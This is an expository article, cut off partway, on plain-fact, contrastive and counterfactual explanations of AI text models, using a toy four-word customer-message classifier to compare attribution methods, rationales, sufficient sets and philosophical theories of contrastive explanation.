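# Plain-fact, contrastive and counterfactual explanations of text-based AI models

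## One prediction, three questions

An explanation of an AI model's output answers a question about that output. Plain-fact explanations address why the model gave this output, contrastive explanations address why it gave this one rather than another, and counterfactual explanations address what change to the input would have produced a different one. Explainable AI, the research field that produces these explanations, works mostly on neural networks. A neural network reaches a decision through millions or billions of multiplications, and a person would learn almost nothing about the reasons for the decision by reading through them. A much smaller example is therefore easier to start with.

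### A classifier with four words

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose a shop uses one to sort customer messages into Returns, Delivery and Billing. In this classifier, four words carry scores, and every other word adds nothing.

| Word | Returns | Delivery | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| broken | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| late | 0 | 2 | 0 |
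| invoice | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A customer writes, "My phone came late and broken." The scores add up to 5 for Returns, 4 for Delivery and 0 for Billing. The message goes to Returns because that total is the highest.

This is a small version of a real design. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) teaches students the same design, with one weight for each pairing of a word with a class, a count of each word in the document, and a rule that picks the class with the highest score. Word order doesn't affect the result. In practice, the vocabulary is much larger, and a training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples.

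The totals 5, 4 and 0 are logits, the raw scores a model gives to its possible outputs before anything turns them into probabilities. The function that does the turning is softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(Returns) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴ + e⁰) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6 + 1) ≈ 0.727

The same calculation gives Delivery a probability of about 0.268 and Billing about 0.005. Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, and the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A word that added 2 to all three scores would not change any probability. Returns scores one point higher than Delivery, so it is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

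A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, ends with the same step but has a much longer list of labels. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its labels are all the tokens that could come next, often tens of thousands. The model computes a logit for each token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The logits come from a deep network instead of a four-row table like the one in the shop's classifier, so nobody can simply read off which input words led to the prediction.

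### Three questions about the label

The questions are easier to state with the terms "fact" and "foil". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the output the model gave, and the person asking compares it with a foil, an output the model did not give. Here the fact is Returns, and the foil can be either Delivery or Billing.

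*Why Returns?* A plain-fact explanation answers this with no alternative named: because the message contains "broken" and "phone", and both words count towards Returns.

*Why Returns rather than Delivery?* A contrastive explanation cites what separates the fact (Returns) from the foil (Delivery). The model chose Returns over Delivery because "broken" counts only towards Returns and outweighs "late", which counts towards Delivery. The explanation no longer includes "phone", but it would if the foil were Billing, since "phone" favours Returns over Billing.

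*What change to the message would have produced another label?* A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. For example, if the customer had written "My phone came late", the label would have been Delivery. Unlike the other two answers, which point to words in the customer's message, this one is itself a message and can include words the customer didn't use. Adding "invoice" would have changed the label to Billing, which no ranking of the words in the original message would show.

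*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives its models a definition in which the edit reveals "what should have been different to observe the opposite outcome". This definition works for a yes-or-no task, but three labels have no opposite, so a person may have to name the other label they mean to get a useful answer.

The same differences appear in language models. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the opening "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Standard methods for explaining why it predicted "barking" tend to give most weight to the preceding word, "from". This is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end in "-ing" too. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the most important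 word was "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking", it was "stop". One prediction therefore had three different explanations, and there are many more possible foils in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

All of these questions concern a single output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, calls explanations of a single output local. Global explanations describe how a model works across all its inputs. The score table is a complete global explanation of the shop's classifier but a rather poor local one, because its biggest number is the 6 for "invoice", a word the customer never used.

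The names of the three types are less settled than the questions. Yin and Neubig use "contrastive" for why the model chose one output instead of another and "counterfactual" for how to modify the input so that the other becomes more likely. *MetaExplainer* (2025), a framework that produces several types of explanation, also separates the two by the question each answers. Other papers do not separate them this way. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) addresses the question of why a model predicted one thing and not another, but defines a "contrastive explanation" as a minimal set of input features whose change alters the prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) begins a passage headed "Counterfactual explanations" by defining a contrastive explanation. The question an explanation answers is therefore a better guide to its type than its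 label.

### How a right answer goes wrong

The word "phone" is a correct part of the answer to "Why Returns?", since it supplied two of the five points. It is a wrong answer to "Why Returns rather than Delivery?", because it also supplied two points to Delivery. It also fails as a counterfactual, because the message still goes to Returns when the word is deleted.

Miller gives the everyday example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. People usually don't state the alternative. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of questions that people put to a robot, only 28% of the why-questions named an explicit contrast, as in "Why did you decide to pick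 an orange and not any other fruit?" Philosophers dispute whether the other 72% all have an unstated alternative. Either way, whoever answers has to guess what the person wanted to know.

Confusing a plain-fact answer with a counterfactual one can do more practical harm. The usual plain-fact explanation is a set of attributions: one number for each input word or feature, giving how much it raised or lowered an output score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, constructed a case in which the largest attribution belongs to a feature that has no influence on the decision at all. Three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each have the value 1. The system decides "yes" whenever this score reaches 1:

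A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

With all three features present, the score is 22. Fernández-Loría and colleagues computed Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution that averages a feature's effect on the score over every possible order of adding the features. The values were 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. A₃ never affects the decision, whatever the values of the other two features, even though its Shapley value makes it look like the main reason for the "yes". With A₃ set to 0, the score is 2, which is still above the threshold. The decision changes to "no" only when both A₁ and A₂ are set to 0.

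Computing the attributions for the decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which removes A₃ from the explanation. However, a second system that decides "yes" only when A₁ and A₂ are both 1 has exactly the same attributions, and changing either feature alone is enough to flip its decision. A person who wanted a different outcome would need different advice for each system, and the attributions can't be used to tell which advice applies.

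*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers a way to describe what is missing. Counterfactuals show whether a feature is necessary for the output, while attribution methods tend to show whether it is sufficient. A₁ and A₂ are each sufficient but not necessary for a "yes" in the first of the two systems, and each necessary but not sufficient in the second.

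The problem extends beyond hand-picked formulas. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete (the numbers add up to the gap between the output and a baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions). Shapley values have both properties. If the class of models is flexible enough, a user of such a method cannot tell from the attributions alone how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, not even whether it would go up or down. The shop's classifier only adds up word scores, so the theorem does not apply to it, and you can tell from the scores what happens when you delete a word. In that respect, the example makes attributions look more informative than they are for more flexible models.

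People readily use an explanation to answer a question it doesn't address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The interviewees saw one explanation at a time and answered questions about it, including some that the explanation could not answer. Seven of the nine assumed that the features a counterfactual proposed to change were the most important ones behind the current score. Four made a similar mistake with attributions, thinking a negative number showed which way to change the feature. Showing them all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some interviewees used the second explanation to confirm their misreading of the first.

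A follow-up online study with 316 people measured this. Among those who saw only attributions, with a brief note on what attributions communicate, 67.6% of answers were right when the attributions contained the answer. When they did not, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people chose it only 28.7% of the time. Some of these errors probably came from an ordinary reluctance to answer "cannot tell" on a test. But when a chatbot pointed out what the attributions could not show and then supplied an explanation that could, the figure rose to 65.7%, so a correctable misunderstanding caused much of the error. The study used tables of financial data, but it's hard to see why people would avoid the same mistake with text.

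### Faithful, or merely convincing

An explanation can address the right question and still be false. Suppose the shop adds a second program that writes an explanation under each label, and under this one it writes, "The customer wants to send back a damaged phone." That may be true of the customer, but it is false as an account of how the classifier chose the label, because the classifier has no score for what anybody wants.

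In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons. If the judge mistakes that account for the model's actual reasoning, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. Lyu and colleagues point to experiments in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation hid this, leaving users to believe that the model was harmless.

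The fact that an explanation helps people is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be a false report of what the model had relied on. Usefulness is still worth measuring, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts it as a third quality, utility, alongside the other two.

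Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will pass a strict test, since an explanation simplifies the model and will always fail to match it on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Faithfulness is easy to check for the shop's classifier, because its four rows of scores are its entire reasoning and anyone can compare an explanation with them.

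## Plain-fact explanations: what they answer and how they are computed

When the shop's classifier labels "My phone came late and broken" as Returns, the simplest question is why. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber call this a plain-fact question and give it the form "Why does object *a* have property P?" Here *a* is the message and P is the label Returns. The question involves one object and one property, without any comparison.

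In Miller's summary of their view, people typically ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. An answer to a plain-fact question should follow an uninterrupted causal chain that leads to the fact. Most of the other writers Miller surveys think even plain-fact questions have an unstated foil.

People can be curious about things they expected. Grimm (2008) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who imagines beings that watch the sun set and the moon rise, come to expect it, and never wonder why it happens. Humans do wonder, and a shop manager who expected the label Returns might still want to know how the program reached it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) similarly separates "what" and "why" questions about AI systems from "why not" and "what if"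 questions. It suggests that an observer who expected the outcome could ask what properties of the system and the input led to it.

Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, give "Why did John steal a bike?" as an example of a plain-fact question. They note that most classical philosophical theories of explanation focus on such questions, including those of Carl Hempel, who derived events from general laws, Wesley Salmon, who traced causal mechanisms, and Philip Kitcher, who looked for patterns that unify many facts. Weber and Van Bouwel doubt that causal explanations share any general structure, but they set minimum requirements. An explanation must cite causes, the events it cites must have happened, and there must be evidence that causes of that sort have that sort of effect. For the shop's classifier, "Because the message contains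 'refund'" fails because the word isn't in the message, and "Because the message contains 'my'" fails because "my" has no effect on any score.

In the shop's case, the unbroken chain is short, running from three words through their scores and totals to the label. A language model's chain consists of billions of arithmetic operations. The philosopher David Lewis writes in *Causal Explanation* that the only question about real causal histories is whether they are "infinite or merely enormous". A language model's is finite, but still too long for anyone to use. According to Miller, people rarely expect the complete cause of anything and pick one or two causes out of a great many. He adds that extracting and displaying a causal chain does not amount to explaining.

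Some researchers try to recover the steps between a model's input and its output. One method, circuit tracing, reconstructs the computation inside the model. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), it takes much more computation than simpler methods and is more closely tied to one model design. The simpler methods connect the input words directly to the output.

### Contributions and guarantees

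Such a method can report each word's contribution, meaning how much the word counted towards the output. In the shop's message, "broken" contributes 3 to the Returns score, "phone" contributes 2 and "late" contributes 0. The method can instead report a sufficient set, meaning a set of words that fixes the output whatever happens to the rest. "Broken" is a sufficient set by itself if the other words can only be deleted. Returns beats Delivery by 3 to 2 without "phone" and by 5 to 2 without "late".

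The feature with the largest contribution may not be enough to produce the decision by itself. In the formula that Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed, A₃ had the largest attribution, but A₃ alone gives a score of 0 and the decision "no". Conversely, a sufficient set can leave out "phone" even though it contributes two points. A list of contributions and a sufficient set are both reasonable answers to "Why Returns?", so readers need to know which one they have been given.

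### Gradients

Gradients are usually the cheapest way to compute contributions. The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score rises as the input increases. If xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs and f is the score to explain, then gradient times input is:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The Returns score is 2 × phone + 3 × broken + 0 × late. Its gradient with respect to "broken" is 3 and the word occurs once, so the word's attribution is 3. "Phone" gets 2 and "late" gets 0.

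A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products to get one attribution per token. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Simonyan and colleagues, who used the gradient of a class score to find the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token at once. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the prediction took 0.069 seconds.

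The drawback is that a gradient describes only what happens right around the actual input. Suppose the shop adds the word "smashed" to its classifier but doesn't want customers to score twice for the same damage, so it caps the damage points at 3:

Returns = 2 × phone + 3 × min(1, broken + smashed)

The message "My phone came broken and smashed" scores 5. Its two damage words are already past the cap, so slightly increasing either one doesn't change the score, and both their gradients are 0. Gradient times input therefore assigns 2 to "phone" and 0 to "broken" and "smashed", even though those two words together contributed most of the score.

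Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x⁰ to the real one:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)] dα

The path runs from an empty message, the baseline, to the real one. In the first half, the damage words are below the cap and each has a gradient of 3. In the second half, each has a gradient of 0, so each gets an attribution of 1.5. With the 2 for "phone", the attributions add up to 5, which is the difference between the scores of the real message and the empty one. This is the completeness property, which Shapley values also have.

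Completeness can fail in current language models. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) first checked his program on a linear model, where it matched the exact answer to within a relative error of 0.00001. He then ran it on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model can switch sub-networks abruptly along the path, and gradients do not capture the resulting jumps. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the attributions' total and the actual change in score was 47% of that change. When Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap fell to 17%.

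The attributions can still be useful. Nguyen deleted tokens in the order of their attributions, and this ranking did better than random rankings for 91% of the output tokens he tested. The size of the completeness gap had little to do with how well the ranking performed. Nguyen notes that the impossibility theorem for attribution methods doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on this model because completeness fails, but a method isn't informative just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

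### Erasing one token at a time

Erasure needs no calculus. Delete a word, run the model again and record how far the score falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "broken", the Returns score falls from 5 to 2, so "broken" gets 3. "Phone" gets 2 and "late" gets 0, the same as before. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied this idea to neural language processing in 2016. It works on any model that a person can run, even without access to the model's gradients. It requires one extra run per token, or 2,000 runs for a 2,000-token document.

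Erasure can miss important words when any one of them is enough to produce the same prediction. If you delete "broken" from "My phone came broken and smashed", the model's score stays at 5 because "smashed" is still there. Deleting only "smashed" has no effect either, so both words get an importance of 0 and the explanation leaves out the damage.

Weber and Van Bouwel retell an example of this problem from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it. Erasure tests only for dependence, which is a serious limitation for plain-fact questions, because someone who asks why the bottle broke wants to know that Suzy's rock hit it.

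Another objection is that erasing words makes text unnatural. The shop's classifier handles "My came late and broken" like any other message, but a language model has learned from text that people wrote, so the gap itself may affect its output. Filling the gap with a blank token or a row of zeros doesn't help much, because the model saw few inputs like that in training. Putting in another word that fits makes the text natural again, but then the test measures the effect of swapping "broken" for "scratched", for example, instead of the effect of removing "broken".

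*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead computes its scores from the probabilities that a model gives to tokens in context, so the method works for any language model that makes those probabilities available. The evaluation covers eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how well the scores would work on other kinds of text.

### Many erasures at once

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, deletes words in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. It works like this:

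1. Make many copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight π, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Find the linear formula that best matches the model's scores.

The formula is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the weights w to minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, usually with a limit on how many words can have a nonzero weight. The weights are the attributions. On the shop's original message they are again 3, 2 and 0, because the classifier is itself a linear formula and LIME recovers it.

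The capped classifier is not linear, so the fit is imperfect. If all the copies count equally, the best formula gives 2 to "phone", 1.5 to each damage word and 0.75 to the constant w₀. It predicts a score of 5.75 for the full message, but the classifier gives 5. If LIME counts almost only the original and the copies with one word missing, the values for the damage words drop towards 0, as they do with erasure. The user chooses how fast a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and there is no obviously correct setting.

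Shapley values average over deletions in a fixed way. Let N be the set of n words and f(S) the score when the message keeps only the words in S. The Shapley value of word i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The last bracket is what word i adds to a message that already has the words in S. The factor in front is the share of orderings in which exactly those words come before word i. In the original message, "broken" adds 3 in every ordering, so its value is 3. Under the capped classifier, it adds 3 when it comes before "smashed" and 0 when it comes after, so its value is the average, 1.5.

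Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The number of word sets doubles with each extra word, and a 30-word message has more than a billion, so programs estimate the values from a sample of the sets. Most sets are fragments of a message, so the objection to unnatural text applies more strongly here than to erasing one word.

### Why the methods disagree

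All five methods give 3, 2 and 0 for the original message. For "My phone came broken and smashed", they split into two camps:

| Method | phone | broken | smashed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5, plus a constant of 0.75 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

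All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Gradient times input and erasure measure what one change to the actual message would do, while the other methods divide up the points the message received. The plain-fact question is about where those points came from, so the zeros answer it less well, though they would be useful to someone who wanted to know whether removing one word would help.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. A more negative change means that the method found tokens the model relied on more. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one for predicting the last word of an English passage and the other for translating from German.

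| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, last word | Gemma-3 1B, last word | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.67 | −1.20 |

Every method in the table beats a random choice in every column, so the attributions contain information about the models. But Integrated Gradients does far worse than gradient times input in two columns and better in the third, even though it was designed to fix the weaknesses of simple gradients. A user can't assume that the best method for one model will be the best for the next.

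Fisher Scope, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues propose, measures how strongly a small change to a token could shift the model's whole probability distribution, regardless of which word the model predicted. It and a related method, which tracks the model's confidence, were significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on.

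That may not be a better answer to "why this word?", because Fisher Scope gives the same ranking whichever word someone asks about.

The test has limits too. It scores the correct next token, which isn't always the one the model would have chosen. It also judges attributions by erasing tokens, so it also has the problem of unnatural text. As a check, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens in place of zeros.

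Attributions also depend on which score they explain. The contributions of 3, 2 and 0 explain the Returns logit. If erasure is applied to the probability of Returns instead, deleting "late" raises it from 0.727 to 0.947, so the contribution of "late" changes from 0 to −0.22. The contribution of "phone" falls from 2 to 0.02, because the probability also depends on the other labels' scores, and "phone" helps Delivery as much as it helps Returns. Nguyen found the same sensitivity in OLMoE. He ranked the prompt tokens by their attributions to the logit, probability and log-probability of the same output token, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the score it explains.

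### Explaining text that a model generates

When a language model writes a text, its own earlier tokens are part of the input and can receive attributions too. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which the model had just written. This correctly explains the last step, but someone who wants to know which English word led to "noir" should hold the French words fixed and compute attributions for the prompt alone, which gives "black".

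Nguyen measured attributions for 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. When he restricted the attributions to the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

He uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first kind of result for the second. Suppose a model summarises a report and includes a false claim, and the attributions for that claim fall mostly on the summary's earlier words. An engineer might conclude that the report did not contribute to the error and adjust how the model generates text, even though a misleading passage in the report caused the error.

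Considering only the prompt's direct effect on an output can understate its influence, because the prompt can also act through the model's earlier words. Say a model has to multiply 3 by 4 and double the result, and it writes "12" and then "24". Suppose that 80% of the attribution for "24" falls on "12" and 20% falls directly on the prompt. Counting only the direct part gives the prompt 20%, even though "12" came from the 3 and the 4 in the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes building a graph of these influences and following every path back to the prompt, which would get 100% in this example. This is closer to the unbroken chain that Van Bouwel and Weber wanted, but its links are tokens, and the computation between them stays hidden.

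Explaining long texts also takes more time. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which capture how one token changes the effect of another. It took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens each. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds, and the score on an erasure test fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

Reading the result may be a bigger problem than computing it. A 16-token answer to a 2,048-token prompt has 32,768 prompt attributions, one for each pairing of an answer token with a prompt token. Software can highlight the top few, but the causes the reader sees, and therefore the explanation, then depend on the cutoff.

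### Rationales

A rationale avoids the long list of numbers by selecting a piece of the input and presenting it as the reason for the output. For the shop's message it might be the single word "broken". One way to get a rationale is to compute attributions and keep the highest. Another is to build the selection into the model, as Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola did in 2016. In their design, one network selects words and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

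prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of breaks between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

The second network receives only the selected words, so the prediction is based on them. But the first network processes the whole text, and the rationale doesn't explain why it selected those words. In principle, the first network could determine the label itself and pass it on through an arbitrary code, for instance by selecting a comma for Returns and a full stop for Delivery. The rationale would then be short and sufficient for the second network, but uninformative to a reader.

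In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales. Comprehensiveness is how far the output's probability falls when you delete the rationale, and sufficiency is how far it falls when you keep only the rationale. Deleting "broken" lowers the probability of Returns from 0.727 to 0.117, a comprehensiveness of 0.61. Keeping only "broken" raises it to 0.909, a sufficiency of −0.18. Each score comes from a single edit, so a rationale can do well on sufficiency even if the output would change when you edited the other words in some other way.

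### Sets that provably suffice

A provably sufficient set comes with a guarantee that covers every allowed change to the rest of the input. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, define it as follows. Let h(x) be the model's decision for input x. A set of features S is sufficient if

h(z) = h(x) for every allowed input z that agrees with x on S

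The complete input always meets this condition, so the aim is to find a small set. The usual procedure starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time. It leaves a feature out if a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, can show that the decision holds whatever value the feature takes. Otherwise it puts the feature back. If the only change allowed to the shop's message is deleting words, the procedure removes "phone" and "late" from the set and keeps "broken".

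The order of release can affect the result. For example, a classifier might choose Returns if a message contains "broken" or contains both "wrong" and "size". If a message contains all three words, releasing "broken" first leaves "wrong" and "size", neither of which can then be released. Releasing "wrong" first allows "size" to be released too, which leaves only "broken". Both results are subset-minimal, meaning no word in them is redundant, but only "broken" is the smallest possible set.

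Finding the smallest set is extremely hard for neural networks in general. Even checking a single candidate is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast, and in the worst case the search needs exponentially many checks. The search is much easier for additive models, such as the shop's classifier, in which each feature contributes separately. Returns leads Delivery by one point. Deleting "phone" leaves that lead unchanged, deleting "late" widens it, and deleting "broken" reduces it by three points. You can tell from these effects which words to release without trying combinations.

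Words often interact, as "not" does with "broken", and an additive model can't represent these interactions. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes as hard as it is for general networks even if each part of the model combines only a small, fixed number of features. One way they avoid this difficulty is to use models in which the interactions overlap very little. The other is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which the decision must hold even if different parts of the model receive different values for the same released feature. No real input could give one feature two values, so this test rejects some sets that are in fact sufficient, but it lets the verifier check each part separately. Across nine benchmarks, their explanations were smaller than those of standard algorithms and often faster to compute. However, the models were built for this purpose, and today's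 large language models do not have the same structure.

For text, someone also has to decide which changes to allow. Refaeli and colleagues allow only inputs within a set distance of the original, which makes sense for measurements such as age or blood pressure. But the points between two words' embeddings correspond to no word, so a guarantee for a small distance might not cover any edit a person could make.

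For the shop's classifier, this decision changes how many conditions the explanation needs. "Broken" is sufficient if words may only be deleted. If the customer may also add "invoice", Billing scores 6 points and Returns 5, so the smallest sufficient set becomes the presence of "broken" and the absence of "invoice". If words may also be repeated, a second "late" raises Delivery's score to 6, so the explanation must also fix the number of times "late" occurs. The explanation grows from one condition to three even though the label and the classifier stay the same, and a model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens could require many more.

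## Contrastive explanations: why this rather than that

Someone who asks a contrastive question names a foil, the alternative to the actual output, so the explainer can leave out causes that don't bear on the choice between the two. For example, an answer to "Why Returns rather than Delivery?" can omit that the message lacked the word "invoice", which only affects Billing.

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used in 1981 to make an early case for contrastive questions. A journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Garfinkel concluded that what we explain is a "state of affairs together with a definite space of alternatives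 to it".

At about the same time, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and he called the set of alternatives implied by the question its contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question, but it doesn't answer the second. The largest possible contrast class is the list of three labels for the shop's classifier, and the whole vocabulary for a language model predicting the next token.

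An answer also has to be relevant. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, repeat an old complaint that van Fraassen relied on relevance without analysing it. Once you know the foil, you still need a rule for choosing which causes to cite, and David Lewis and Peter Lipton proposed different rules.

### Where Lewis and Lipton part

Lewis says that to explain why P happened rather than Q, you should cite something in the causal history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, if Q had happened instead. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, but he would have gone to any of the others for the same reason, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of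 them.

Suppose Oxford had invited him too. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it was a cause of the trip to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford.

Lipton's own rule is the difference condition. The explanation has to cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". If only Monash sent an invitation, the invitation explains the choice, because there was no corresponding one from Oxford. If both did, it doesn't. The two rules differ in what they compare:

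- **Lewis:** the actual history of P with the history Q would have had
- **Lipton:** the actual history of P with the actual history of Q's not happening

Lewis could try to rescue his rule by applying it to types of cause. When both universities invite him, the revised rule correctly rules out the invitation as an explanation, because an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But if he only ever goes where someone invites him, the revised rule also rules out the invitation when Monash alone invites him, even though it is then a good explanation.

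The shop's message is a case of two invitations, because "broken" points to Returns and "late" points to Delivery. Under Lewis's rule, "broken" fully explains why the label is Returns rather than Delivery. Under Lipton's rule it doesn't, if "late" is the event that corresponds to "broken", because "late" is also in the message. Returns scores higher than Delivery because "broken" is worth 3 points and "late" is worth 2. Lipton makes the same point about an essay prize. To explain why Kate won rather than Frank, it isn't enough to say that she wrote a good essay, because hers had to be better than his.

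Lipton's rule therefore gets closer to how a classifier decides, but it requires something to be absent on the foil's side, where here there is only something smaller. He admits that he has no definition of a "corresponding" event and no rule for cases where several differences work against each other. This is a large gap for text models, because most messages contain words that favor different labels.

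He also concedes that the rule is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even though there was no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. A classifier is easier to deal with because it computes a total for Delivery even when another label scores higher, so the foil has a history we can inspect.

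### Are these just two plain-fact questions?

In 1988 the philosopher D. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not-Q?", because the question presupposes that P is true and Q is not. If he is right, a contrastive question is a plain-fact question about a slightly longer fact, and contrastive explanations are not a separate type.

Lipton replied that explaining "P and not-Q" requires explaining both P and not-Q, and that people can answer the contrastive question without fully explaining either. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods by comparing five features against a table. If an animal doesn't match any row on all five, the program outputs "Unknown".

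| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

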